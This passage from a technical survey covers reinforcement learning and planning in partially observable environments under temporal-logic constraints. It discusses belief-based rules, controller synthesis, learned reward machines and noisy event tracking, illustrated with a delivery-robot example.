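If the policy misses the target, g is negative and λ rises. For example, with B = 10, η = 2 and λ = 5, a policy that reaches 0.6 when the target is 0.8 raises λ to about 6. The update is a "no-regret" rule, which means that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

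After K rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture of all K policies. Before each run, the agent picks one at random and follows it throughout. With an exact solver, a suitable step size and no other constraint, the expected reward is at most 2B√(2 ln 3 / K) below the optimum. The probability of satisfaction can fall short by at most

(R_max − R* + 2B√(2 ln 3 / K)) / B,

where R_max is the best reward without the constraint and R* is the best with it. A larger B can tighten the constraint, but the algorithm then needs more rounds to keep the same bound on reward.

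The bounds are loose in practice. For B = 5 and K = 100, the reward could fall short by about 1.5 under the bounds, which is more than the total reward the policies earned in the corresponding tests. When the required probability was 0.9, the agent achieved probabilities of 0.89, 0.90 and 0.92 for B = 5, 50 and 500, while its reward fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

In another test, a hazard was in one of two corners. The agent's sensor detected it 90% of the time in the bottom-left corner but 10% of the time in the top-right, where the reward was higher. The agent usually passed near the bottom-left corner to find out where the hazard was, visited its goal, and then settled in the safe corner. It satisfied the formula with probability 0.81, slightly below the required 0.85.

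In rare runs, the agent ignored the constraint completely and pursued the reward. This can happen because the constraint applies to the average over all the policies in the mixture, so some of them may violate it badly. An operator with a thousand robots might accept that, but someone who relies on a single robot for a single run probably would not.

### Rules about what the agent believes

The formulas so far describe the world. A designer can also write rules about the agent's beliefs, such as "be 95% sure that the corridor is dry before entering". Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, do this with inequality LTL (iLTL), whose basic statements are inequalities about the belief. With b(*dry*) for the probability that the courier gives to a dry floor, the rule reads:

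(¬*corridor* U (b(*dry*) > 0.95)) ∨ G ¬*corridor*

The courier either stays out until it is sure enough or never enters. Unlike G ¬*wet*, the courier can check this rule itself, because it can compute its own belief. The planner can therefore combine beliefs with the automaton's states into a product in which the courier always knows its current state, including its progress.

Obeying a rule about beliefs does not guarantee that the corresponding rule about the world holds. Suppose the courier can read the sensor as often as it likes and enters once it is 95% sure the corridor is dry. It needs one more "dry" reading than "wet" readings, which brings its confidence to 97.3%. On a wet day it gets that extra "dry" reading with probability 1/9, so it enters a wet corridor in 0.2 × 1/9 ≈ 2.2% of runs. In those runs it obeys the belief rule but violates G ¬*wet*. The reverse happens when the courier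 crosses a dry corridor without checking.

Like a shield with a threshold for each action, the belief rule limits the risk of each entry but not the total risk. If the sensor is less reliable than the model assumes, the courier's confidence is too high and each entry is riskier than it estimates.

Wang and colleagues want the agent to maximise its reward while its beliefs satisfy the formula with certainty. They describe the transition and observation probabilities as unknown, but their belief update uses both, so the method needs a model. They report no experiments. Their algorithm also represents the best probability of satisfaction as the maximum of several linear functions, as in point-based planning. Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, point out that this doesn't work for goals defined on beliefs.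 For instance, if the goal is to be 95% sure, a courier that can take no more readings has no chance of satisfying it at 94% and is certain to satisfy it at 96%, and the maximum of a finite set of linear functions cannot jump from 0 to 1 in this way.

Xuan and Wang use Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only beliefs that the agent can reach from its current one. Each simulation samples a state from the belief and plays out actions and observations from there. At each history h in the tree, it chooses the action a with the highest

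V(h, a) + c√(ln N(h) / N(h, a)),

where V is the average result so far, N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the action that looks best, makes an observation and searches again. As the number of simulations grows, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action approaches zero, provided the search looks far enough ahead.

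They tested this with a drone looking for a moving target on a 4 × 4 grid. The drone had to become more than 90% sure of the target's position before going to a landing zone. A rule about the true positions could not express this requirement, because a drone directly above the target may still be unsure where the target is. The drone succeeded in 87 of 100 runs, after 41 steps on average. Four of the 13 failures exceeded the limit of 100 steps, and the researchers attribute the rest to randomness in the search. A run counted as a success if the drone was confident enough, even if the target was somewhere else.

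### Certifying part of a belief

Zhou and colleagues return to formulas about the world and to full LTL. They replace the optimistic reward with one that never exceeds what some policy can achieve. The new reward relies on winning supports, which are sets of possible states from which a single policy satisfies the formula with probability one.

For the courier with one attempt left, there are four possible situations:

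| Corridor | Long route | Probability | Crossing works | Long route works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | open | 0.56 | yes | yes |
| dry | blocked | 0.24 | yes | no |
| wet | open | 0.14 | no | yes |
| wet | blocked | 0.06 | no | no |

The two dry situations form a winning support with a total probability of 0.8, because crossing works in both. The two open situations form another, with a total of 0.7. An agent that could see the full state could succeed in three of the four situations, which total 0.94, but no single choice works in all three. The courier's guaranteed probability of success is therefore 0.8, the larger of the two supports' totals. If the courier reads the sensor first, this probability becomes 0.973 after "dry" and 0.7 after "wet", for an average of 0.902.

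The full method has five steps:

1. It builds the product of the POMDP and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, and finds the sets of states in which an agent with full sight could satisfy the formula forever.
2. It considers only belief supports that overlap these sets. This can greatly reduce the number of supports to examine.
3. Among these supports, it looks for groups within which the agent can stay forever. It certifies a group if some policy that looks only at the support satisfies the formula from every possible true state. Other winning supports always lead to a certified one, so the search can find the way there.
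4. It gives a belief a reward of 1 if its whole support is certified. Otherwise the reward is the largest probability that the belief gives to any one certified support, or 0 if it contains none.
5. A tree search looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

Ordinary tree search follows one sampled state at a time, so it cannot directly compute a reward that depends on the whole belief. Zhou and colleagues therefore store the belief support at each point in the tree and add an action for each certified support that the stored support contains. Taking this action stops exploration and follows the policy for that certified support. The reward is 1 if the sampled state is in the certified support and 0 otherwise, so the action's average reward approaches the probability that the belief assigns to that support.

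The search can then compare stopping with gathering more information. In one example, the only certified support has probability 0.1 under the current belief. Stopping there guarantees a success probability of only 0.1, but one more action raises the guarantee to 0.73. Once the agent stops exploring, its true probability of success is at least the probability of the chosen support. In practice, this probability is an estimate from sampled states.

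A small test shows the difference from the optimistic reward. The agent must visit state s₃ or s₈ infinitely often and never enter s₂ or s₇. The only certified support is {s₈}. The search finds a five-action route that leads to s₈ with probability 0.8 and to the forbidden s₇ with probability 0.2. The agent then follows the policy for s₈, so it satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.8.

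The optimistic method of Bouton and colleagues reports a probability of 1 on the same problem. It treats s₃, an intermediate state, as a success and stops planning there. Its plan therefore lacks the action the agent needs later to move on, and the actual probability of satisfaction is zero. A deterministic controller with one node, in the style of Sharan and Burdick, also scores zero, but this is a weak comparison because more nodes might help.

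On larger problems, the method found policies with these probabilities of satisfaction:

| Task | Grid sizes | Probability of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sample a good rock, then exit, and never touch a bad one | 4, 5, 7 | 0.453, 0.326, 0.180 |
| Collect a good rock and stay there forever | 4, 5, 7 | 0.469, 0.455, 0.003 |
| Reach goal 1 and avoid traps | 10, 50, 100, 120 | 0.689, 0.334, 0.272, 0.000 |
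| Visit goal 1 infinitely often and avoid traps | 10, 50, 100, 120 | 0.726, 0.530, 0.308, 0.058 |
| Follow every visit to goal 2 with one to goal 1, and avoid traps | 10, 50, 100, 120 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The largest product had 43,200 states. Computing the rewards took about three minutes, and so did planning. The last task is easier than it looks, because an agent that never visits goal 2 only has to avoid the traps.

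The tasks may still be possible on the largest grids, where the results are near zero. Every run that visits goal 1 infinitely often also reaches it once, so the best probability for the third task must be at least as high as for the fourth. But the method found a lower probability for the third task at every grid size, for example 0.334 against 0.530 on the grid of size 50, so it missed much better policies for that task. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the third task's larger automaton, which makes the product larger and requires more simulations. A lower bound of zero is still valid, but the designer cannot use it to judge whether a good policy exists.

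### Learning a controller from a planner

Tree search has to run on the robot at every step, and nobody can check its whole policy in advance. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) use a search-based planner to build a finite-state controller, then verify the controller before deployment. Their method, CPLUS, handles safety formulas such as G ¬*wet*, which the agent must satisfy with probability above a threshold α.

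They first prove that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some finite-state controller does too. A run that stays safe forever almost surely reaches a belief from which the agent can guarantee safety, and some finite-state controller can provide that guarantee. If the original policy reaches such beliefs with probability above α, it does so within some finite number of steps. The new controller can copy the policy for that many steps and switch to the controller that guarantees safety when it reaches such a belief. The proof gives no way to calculate the number of steps in advance. The result does not cover the courier that had to use the corridor on infinitely many days, for which every finite-state controller fails, because that task was more than a safety formula.

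CPLUS therefore lets the controller grow as needed:

1. It asks a search-based planner, DESPOT, which action to take after various histories of observations and actions.
2. It groups histories after which the planner has behaved in the same way so far. Each group becomes a node.
3. A model checker, Storm, computes the controller's probability of staying safe. If this is above α, the algorithm stops.
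4. Otherwise, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. The algorithm looks for a point in them where the controller and the planner choose different actions, uses it to split a node, and repeats the process.

In one example, a robot in a small grid sees only the colours of the cells and has to stay safe with a probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The first controller, with one node, always moves right and eventually takes the robot off the grid. The second, with four nodes, moves right three times and then shuttles between two safe cells of different colours. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so this controller meets the safety requirement.

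Any controller the algorithm returns meets the threshold, even if the planner's advice was poor. The algorithm may fail or run forever, but it is certain to finish if the planner's own policy exceeds the threshold by some margin and needs only finite memory.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, and Storm, which can plan by exploring beliefs up to a limit. CPLUS and PAYNT had 10 minutes for each problem. CPLUS turns tasks that require reaching a target into safety tasks by adding a deadline.

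| Problem and threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes on a 20 × 20 grid, 0.5 | solved 0 of 5 grids | solved 4 of 5 with one node, in 0.01 seconds | probability 0 |
| Move right 50 times, then down, 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 seconds | no solution | probability 1, 1 second |
| Guess which of 5 cards is missing, 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 seconds | no solution | probability 0.85, 8 seconds |
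| Guess which of 5 cards is duplicated, 0.5 | no solution | no solution | probability 0.51, 93 seconds |

PAYNT is extremely fast when a tiny controller is enough but struggles when the task needs more than a few nodes. Storm does well when the number of reachable beliefs is manageable, but it fails on the grids because its fallback policy for beliefs beyond the limit does not keep the robot safe. CPLUS can build large controllers but slows down when there are many different observations. It can also use Storm's policy in place of DESPOT's advice, which reduced the controller for the missing card from 118 nodes to 47 and the time from 45 seconds to 16. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using the tools together because none is best on every problem.

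## Learning with memory when the model is unknown

An agent cannot compute a belief without knowing the transition and observation probabilities. A courier that does not know how often floors are wet or how often its sensor is right has only its record of past actions, observations and rewards. It must learn a summary of that record that is short enough to use but keeps what matters for the task.

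### Networks and automata as memory

A recurrent neural network stores its summary as a list of numbers, h. After action a and observation o, it computes h′ = f(h, a, o). Training adjusts f along with the policy, so the designer does not have to decide what to store. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, note that this kind of memory can in principle deal with every kind of partial observability, including noisy sensors and unannounced changes in how the environment behaves. They cite Ni and colleagues (2021), who found that a well-implemented standard recurrent agent can outperform methods built for one particular kind of partial observability.

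A learned automaton stores its summary as one of a limited number of states, and the propositions that hold at each step determine the next state. The designer supplies the propositions, and the agent learns the states and transitions.

For the courier's floor, the ideal summary is the number of "dry" readings minus the number of "wet" ones, because the chance that the floor is wet depends only on this difference. A recurrent network could learn to approximate this difference without knowing how reliable the sensor is. An automaton can count only up to a fixed limit, but five states, for differences from −2 to 2, are enough for a courier that crosses at 2 and takes the long route at −2.

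### Three machines that pay the same reward

A reward machine can serve as this kind of memory. In the cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues, where the agent sees only the room it is in, the button is in an orange room and the cookie appears at random in a green or a blue one. A hallway joins the three rooms, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The propositions record which room the agent is in, whether a cookie is there, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie. All three of these machines pay 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise:

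| Machine | States | What the current state records |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | nothing |
| Sufficient for an optimal policy | 3 | whether to press the button, look in the blue room or look in the green room |
| Perfect | 4 | whether there is no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, one in the green room or one in the blue room |

The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards is a sensible one to learn when the agent sees the whole state, but it doesn't help here, because an agent in the hallway cannot tell from it whether to head for the button or for a cookie. The three-state machine is enough for an agent that always checks the blue room first. But to find a machine that supports an optimal policy, the learner would have to compute the best policy for every candidate, which takes far too much computation.

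Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for machines that make good predictions. A reward machine is perfect if, for every history that any policy can produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ),

where uₜ is the machine's state at step t. Once the agent has the current observation and the machine state, the rest of the history adds nothing to its predictions of the next observation and reward. The pair of observation and machine state then behaves like the state of an MDP, and an optimal policy for these pairs is also optimal for the POMDP.

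A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. The proof builds a machine with one state per belief and one proposition for every combination of action and observation, so that each step determines the next belief. A courier that can read its sensor only once per run has finitely many beliefs, so the theorem applies. If it can read the sensor as often as it likes, every value of the count gives a different belief and a different probability that the next reading will be "dry". A finite machine can make only finitely many predictions, so no finite machine is perfect in this case.

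### Learning a machine from traces

Predicting raw observations is expensive, especially if they are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead ask the machine to predict which sets of propositions can come next. For a machine state u and a current set of propositions σ, let N(u, σ) contain every set that has followed this combination in the recorded traces. The learner looks for the machine, with at most a given number of states, that minimises

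Σ log |N(u, σ)|,

where the sum runs over all steps of all traces. The formula comes from maximum likelihood. If a machine treats every member of N as equally likely, it gives the event that actually follows a probability of 1/|N|, and the most probable traces are those with the smallest sum of log |N|.

Suppose the agent is in the hallway and has seen a cookie in the green room. The one-state machine does not record this, so five events can follow: entering the orange room, the green room with or without a cookie, or the blue room with or without one. The step adds log 5 ≈ 1.61 to the sum. The four-state machine records that the cookie is in the green room, which rules out finding the green room without a cookie or the blue room with one. Only three events can follow, so the step adds log 3 ≈ 1.10. Without a limit on the number of states, a large enough machine could lower the sum by memorising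 the traces.

The full procedure alternates between learning a machine and learning a policy:

1. The agent acts at random for 200,000 steps and records the propositions.
2. The algorithm removes consecutive repeats, so that eight steps in the hallway count as one.
3. A local search starts from a random machine and repeatedly makes the single change to a transition that lowers the sum most. When no change helps, it starts again from another random machine.
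4. The agent learns a policy that depends on the observation and the machine state.
5. If an event occurs that is not in N(u, σ), the algorithm adds the new trace and searches again. If it finds a better machine, the agent discards its policy and starts learning afresh.

Exact solvers did well on small sets of traces, but local search found better machines on large ones. Local search took less than two and a half minutes on a million recorded steps, using 62 processor cores.

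With unlimited and sufficiently varied traces, every perfect machine within the size limit minimises the sum. But a machine that minimises the sum may not be perfect, because N records only what is possible, not how probable it is. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a hidden force that usually pushes the agent down when it tries to go up, and a button that switches the force off. A perfect machine would record whether the force is on, but the button changes only the probabilities of movements and makes no new event possible, so a machine can minimise the sum without recording the state of the force.

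The courier's sensor has the same problem. Both readings remain possible after any history, so a machine that counts readings scores no better than one that ignores them. Removing repeats loses even more evidence, since it turns two "dry" readings in a row into one. The method suits hidden facts that an agent can determine by looking, such as the location of a cookie, but not facts it can only estimate.

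### The comparison with recurrent networks

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested learned machines in three simulated worlds: the cookie domain, the symbol domain and the two-keys domain. Each has three rooms around a hallway, and the agent's moves fail 5% of the time. In the symbol domain, a sign in one room shows which symbol the agent must reach in the other rooms, and a wrong choice earns a reward of -1. In the two-keys domain, the agent must open two doors to get coffee. It can carry only one key at a time and has to remember where it saw the keys.

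The comparison methods were DDQN, which received the last ten observations, and A3C, ACER and PPO, three deep RL algorithms from 2016 and 2017 that used a recurrent network as memory. All four also received the output of the labelling function. Agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol domain. The comparison methods beat random behaviour but made little progress in any domain. The plots favour the comparison methods, because they show the best result at each point over 30 runs (five for DDQN) for those methods but the median for agents with learned machines.

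Recurrent networks may still be able to solve such tasks despite the large gap, since Ni and colleagues' finding suggests that much depends on the implementation. The worlds also suit automata unusually well, because a few discrete events determine everything the agent needs to remember.

### Why replayed experience becomes misleading

In two of the three worlds, the agents could do well with ordinary learning on observations and machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried a version of Q-learning for reward machines, which replays each step as if the machine had been in every other state. It learned faster and found considerably better policies in the two-keys domain, but it was less stable.

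Replay is valid in an MDP because the machine state does not affect what the environment does next. Under partial observability, the machine state carries information about the hidden state, so the same step can be likely in one machine state and impossible in another. For example, an agent that enters the green room and finds a cookie should not replay this step for the machine state "cookie in the blue room", because it would learn to expect a cookie in the green room when the cookie is in the blue room.

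To limit the damage, the algorithm replays a step for machine state u only if the resulting event is in N(u, σ). This removes impossible steps but not improbable ones. Suppose the courier reads its sensor once in the hall and its machine stores the reading, which is no longer visible at the mouth of the corridor. The courier crosses only after "dry", and 97.3% of these crossings are safe. Safe and unsafe crossings are both possible after "wet" too, so the algorithm also replays all of these crossings for the "wet" state. The courier then concludes that crossing after "wet" is 97.3% safe, when the true figure is 31%.

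### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

A machine that has to predict everything can become large and hard to find. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) splits the prediction between a reward machine and a transition machine. In its example, an agent must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The smallest reward machine has two states, for before and after reaching the toilet. It predicts every reward correctly but does not record whether the agent has the key, so an agent in the corridor can't tell whether the locked room will open.

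A transition machine supplies the missing memory. Like a reward machine, it has states and transitions, but it outputs the next observation, given its current state, the current observation and the action. The agent's policy depends on the observation and the states of both machines.

To infer a machine, the algorithm builds a tree with a separate node for every recorded sequence of events. It then merges nodes unless a merge would give the same observation and action two different results. If the traces cover every state and transition and contain enough evidence to tell all states apart, the result is the smallest correct machine. The algorithm infers the transition machine first and adds its state to the observations before inferring the reward machine. Otherwise, the reward machine would also have to account for rewards that differ only because a door was locked.

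Wu and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that uses integer programming and one that fits a hidden Markov model:

| Grid | Merging nodes | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 seconds | about 5,500 seconds | over 6,000 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 seconds | timed out | timed out |

On a 25 × 25 grid, it took about seven minutes to infer a seven-state transition machine and a two-state reward machine from 1,000 traces. Q-learning with these machines then converged to the optimal policy. Inferred without the transition machine's state, the reward machine had 218 states with 1,000 traces and 15 with 10,000. The researchers did not test the local search of Toro Icarte and colleagues, whose running time depends mainly on its settings.

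The speed depends on a strong assumption that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same history and action always lead to the same observation and reward. A single error by the courier's sensor violates this assumption, because two identical histories can then lead to different readings, and no machine of this kind can reproduce both.

### Automata with sample bounds

In a regular decision process (RDP), a finite automaton reads the actions and observations, and its state and the next action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The agent doesn't know the automaton. An environment is an RDP exactly when it has a perfect reward machine whose propositions record every action and observation. The courier's environment is an RDP with one reading but not with unlimited readings.

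Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, learn the automaton from a fixed set of episodes. For each time step, their algorithm considers the possible continuations of the states found so far and compares what happened after each. It keeps two candidates apart if the frequency of some pattern in their futures differs by at least

√(2 log(4k/δ) / n),

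where k is the number of patterns, δ sets the accepted chance of error and n is the smaller of the two candidates' numbers of recorded futures. With 50 patterns and δ = 0.01, the frequencies must differ by about 0.45 if n is 100 and by about 0.045 if n is 10,000.

The choice of patterns can determine whether learning is feasible. In the "T-maze", the first observation shows whether the goal will be to the left or the right at the end of a corridor. If an agent wandering at random in the middle of the corridor returns to the start, it reveals which case it is in. An earlier algorithm compared exact sequences of steps, and the probability of any one path back shrinks exponentially with the corridor's length. Deb and colleagues use patterns such as "this observation occurs at some point", whose probability approaches 1 in long episodes.

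They prove that, given enough episodes, the algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton with high probability. It requires more episodes when the rarest relevant step is rarer and when the futures of the two most similar states are harder to tell apart. In the experiments, the learned automata supported optimal policies in the T-maze and the cookie domain. The cookie-domain automaton had 91 states, compared with four in the hand-drawn machine, partly because the method creates separate states for each time step. The automaton for a larger navigation task had 5,134 states.

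These bounds assume that the recorded behaviour makes different states distinguishable. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments. Suppose the courier reads its sensor once and always takes the long route after "wet". One model gives a 69% chance of a wet floor after a "wet" reading, and another gives 2.7% after either reading. Both fit the data equally well, because the courier never enters the corridor in the case where they disagree. Recording more runs therefore doesn't change the odds between the two models.

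Murjani and Patel provide an algorithm that decides whether a policy's data could ever distinguish two given models. It goes through the pairs of automaton states that the policy can reach and looks for an action on which the models' predictions differ. It needs no data, and it handled a million pairs in under five seconds. When run on a policy with more freedom, it can also find the shortest experiment that would distinguish the models. In each of the three failed cases, adding that experiment restored the assumption. For the courier, unfortunately, the experiment is to drive into the corridor after a "wet" reading.

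### Recurrent policies for temporal logic

Recurrent networks can also learn tasks written in LTL. *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gave an early design for the product of a POMDP and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. One recurrent network reads the last five observations, and another reads the last three automaton states. A third network combines their outputs and estimates the value of each action. If the agent does not know the automaton, the second network reads the most recent labels instead.

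An agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to repeatedly visit region a and then region b while avoiding traps. Its moves succeeded 90% of the time, and it observed its true cell 90% of the time. In one version, the events were also uncertain, so a visit to region a triggered event a with probability 90% and event b with probability 10%. Agents given automaton states and agents given labels ended up with similar rewards, although those given labels sometimes went to region b first. In a simulated office, a robot that saw only one randomly chosen direction at each step moved back and forth in the hallway before finding its way.

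Li and colleagues report reward curves and sample paths but no probabilities of satisfying the formulas. Their design also avoids some of the main difficulties. The agent always receives correct labels, so it knows its progress on the task even when it is unsure of its position. It takes the automaton's jumps at random instead of learning when to guess. The window of five observations is also short, so a courier's sensor reading would drop out of it after five steps.

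### From a trained network to a verified controller

Nobody can calculate exactly how often a recurrent policy will succeed, since its memory can take infinitely many values. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the network to find a good policy and then replace it with a finite-state controller. Their method, Lexpop, has three steps:

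1. PPO trains a recurrent policy in a fast simulator. The policy sees only observations, so unlike the networks that Carr and colleagues trained in 2019, it can learn to gather information.
2. A second network learns to imitate the policy's recorded actions. At every step, its memory has to pass through a layer that selects one of a fixed number of nodes. Reading off its output for each node and observation gives the controller.
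3. The model checker Storm computes the controller's exact value.

As an alternative for the second step, an automata-learning algorithm called Alergia merges similar histories, but it gives the designer less control over the controller's size. The table compares controllers from the network method, all with three nodes, with those of SAYNT, a leading planner that uses the model directly. Higher is better, and the last three rows are probabilities of success:

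| Task | States | SAYNT, 30 minutes | Recurrent policy, simulated | Extracted controller, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

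Extraction loses little, and on the larger models the extracted controllers clearly outperform SAYNT's. Training took about 23 minutes and extraction took between two and eight minutes. But the simulator and the model checker both require the true model. A robot could learn and extract a controller from real experience alone, but without the true model nobody could compute the controller's value.

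Hudák and colleagues also address the case where the designer can list the possible models but doesn't know which is right. After each round of training, their method finds the model on which the current controller does worst and adds it to the training set. In a drone task with 3,200 possible models, the controllers' worst-case probability of success was about 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. The earlier method did better on the smallest problems.

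Planning for the worst model can make an agent ignore a good sensor. One example is the courier with one reading, one attempt and a long route that may be blocked. Crossing at once succeeds with probability 0.8. Following the sensor succeeds with probability 0.902 if the sensor is right 90% of the time, but 0.788 if it is right only 60% of the time. A courier that doesn't know which accuracy its sensor has does best in the worst case by ignoring the reading and crossing at once. Compared with following the sensor, this lowers its probability of success by 0.102 if the accuracy is 90% and raises it by only 0.012 if the accuracy is 60%.

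### Choosing a form of memory

The automata in these experiments generally needed less experience than the networks. Wu and colleagues inferred their machines for the 25 × 25 grid from 1,000 traces, while Li and colleagues trained for up to 9 million steps on a 10 × 10 grid. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and part of the difference arises because the designer has already reduced each observation to a few propositions for the automata.

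That reduction is also the main risk. If the courier's propositions are only *parcel*, *depot* and *wet*, no machine that reads them can count sensor readings, however much data it receives. To choose the right propositions, a designer must know which past events matter, and may not know this without a model. A recurrent network can learn to use a relevant detail even if the designer did not define a proposition for it.

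An automaton with few states can be easy to read. For example, a person can see at once that the four-state cookie machine records where the cookie is. But a controller with few states can still be large. The controller for evade-n17 has three nodes, and at each node it must specify what to do for each of about 158,000 observations, or about 474,000 entries in total.

A policy's probability of success can be proved only relative to a model, whether or not the policy is readable. Without a model, the designer can still test the policy. If 1,000 independent runs include no wet crossing, the true rate of wet crossings is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to both recurrent networks and automata. The test requires someone who can see whether the floor is wet.

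Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest combining the two forms of memory. For the courier, an automaton could track the delivery stage, which the designer can describe exactly, and a recurrent network could learn how much to trust the sensor.

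## When the agent cannot tell which events have happened

An automaton can track the courier's delivery only if it receives a signal when *parcel* becomes true. Suppose a detector uses camera images of the gripper to identify pick-ups. If it reports a pick-up that did not happen, the automaton moves to "parcel held" and the courier drives to the depot with an empty gripper. If it misses a real pick-up, the courier stays at the shelf, still holding the parcel. A single error can affect the rest of the run because the automaton computes each state from the previous one. Learned machines that serve as memory have the same weakness because they also take propositions as input.

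### Progress as part of the hidden state

Li and colleagues, whose mining robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, describe such problems with four components:

- The environment is a POMDP without rewards.
- A reward machine defines the task.
- The true labelling function determines the machine's real state and the rewards. The agent never sees its output.
- A detector takes the agent's history of observations and actions and returns something that may help, such as a guess at the current propositions. It can be wrong.

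The agent receives the true rewards during training. Afterwards it acts on its observations and the detector's output alone.

In the equivalent POMDP, each state combines an environment state with a machine state, and the detector does not appear. The detector computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so a better detector can make the optimal behaviour easier to learn but cannot change which behaviour is optimal.

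Access to the true labels can change the optimal behaviour, but only if the environment is partially observable. An agent that sees every state and action already has all the information that determines the labels. Li and colleagues give a partially observable example with two states. A coin toss picks the state at the start, the state never changes, and the agent always receives the same observation. One action earns 1 in the first state and the other earns 1 in the second. Without labels, no policy averages more than 0.5 per step. If the agent can see after each step whether a proposition that is true only in the first state holds, it can identify the state after one step and earn 1 on every later step. A policy that relies on true labels in training may therefore be useless without them.

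### Three ways to track progress

Li and colleagues split the agent into a tracker, which estimates the machine's state, and a policy, which reads this estimate along with the history. They compare three trackers:

1. **Naive tracking.** The detector lists the propositions it considers true, and the tracker moves the machine as if the list were correct. The output is a single state with no sign of doubt.
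2. **Independent updating.** The detector gives a probability Pr(σ) for each set of propositions σ. The tracker keeps a belief b over machine states and updates it with b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · Pr(σ), where the sum runs over all u and σ for which the machine moves from u to u′.
3. **Temporal dependency modelling.** A model, typically a recurrent network, looks at the whole history and outputs a belief over machine states directly. It learns from recorded histories that come with the true machine state at each step.

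Suppose the courier is in "no parcel" and the detector gives a 60% probability that the gripper has closed on the parcel. Naive tracking moves to "parcel held". Independent updating assigns 60% probability to "parcel held" and 40% to "no parcel". The recurrent network's estimate depends on how often similar histories in its training data ended with the parcel in the gripper.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews the earlier work on which the first two methods build. An advantage of these methods is that the same detector can serve any new task that uses the same propositions, whereas temporal dependency modelling needs a new model for each machine.

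Li and colleagues call a tracker consistent if some ideal detector would make its belief exactly right after every history. All three trackers are consistent when the agent sees the full state, because an ideal detector then makes no mistakes. Under partial observability, only temporal dependency modelling is still consistent. Naive tracking fails because it cannot represent uncertainty.

Independent updating fails because it cannot use later evidence to revise an earlier conclusion. Suppose the courier crosses the corridor after one "dry" reading, and the tracker assigns a probability of 2.7% to "failed". At the depot, an inspector confirms that the floor was dry. The probability of "failed" should drop to zero, but no transition leads out of "failed", so no later detection can lower it.

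Temporal dependency modelling is consistent if its detector is ideal, but this is a weak reason to use it, because an ideal detector is defined as one that outputs the right belief. How close a real detector comes to that depends on its training data.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Independent updating has a second flaw, which matters more in practice. The mining robot's detector considers only the robot's position and returns the probability that the cell contains gold. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly at a cell with a probability of 0.3. After the first dig, the tracker gives 0.3 to "has gold". The second dig adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, for a total of 0.51. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

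| Digs at the same cell | Independent updating | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 30% |

The correct probability stays at 30% because either every dig at this cell yields gold or none does. The formula would be right for k different cells, each with an independent 30% chance.

The same issue affects the courier's floor sensor. The drop from 2.7% to 0.3% after a second "dry" reading depended on the sensor's errors being independent. If the sensor makes the same error every time it reads the same floor, the second reading adds no information, so the probability stays at 2.7%.

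These errors led to strange behaviour in three of the four test domains:

| Domain | Naive tracking | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and finishes the chores | stays outside | goes in and finishes the chores |
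| Colour matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In the gold mining task, the detector assigns one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of being gold. Naive tracking treats the cell as certain to be gold, so the agent digs there once and then heads for the depot.

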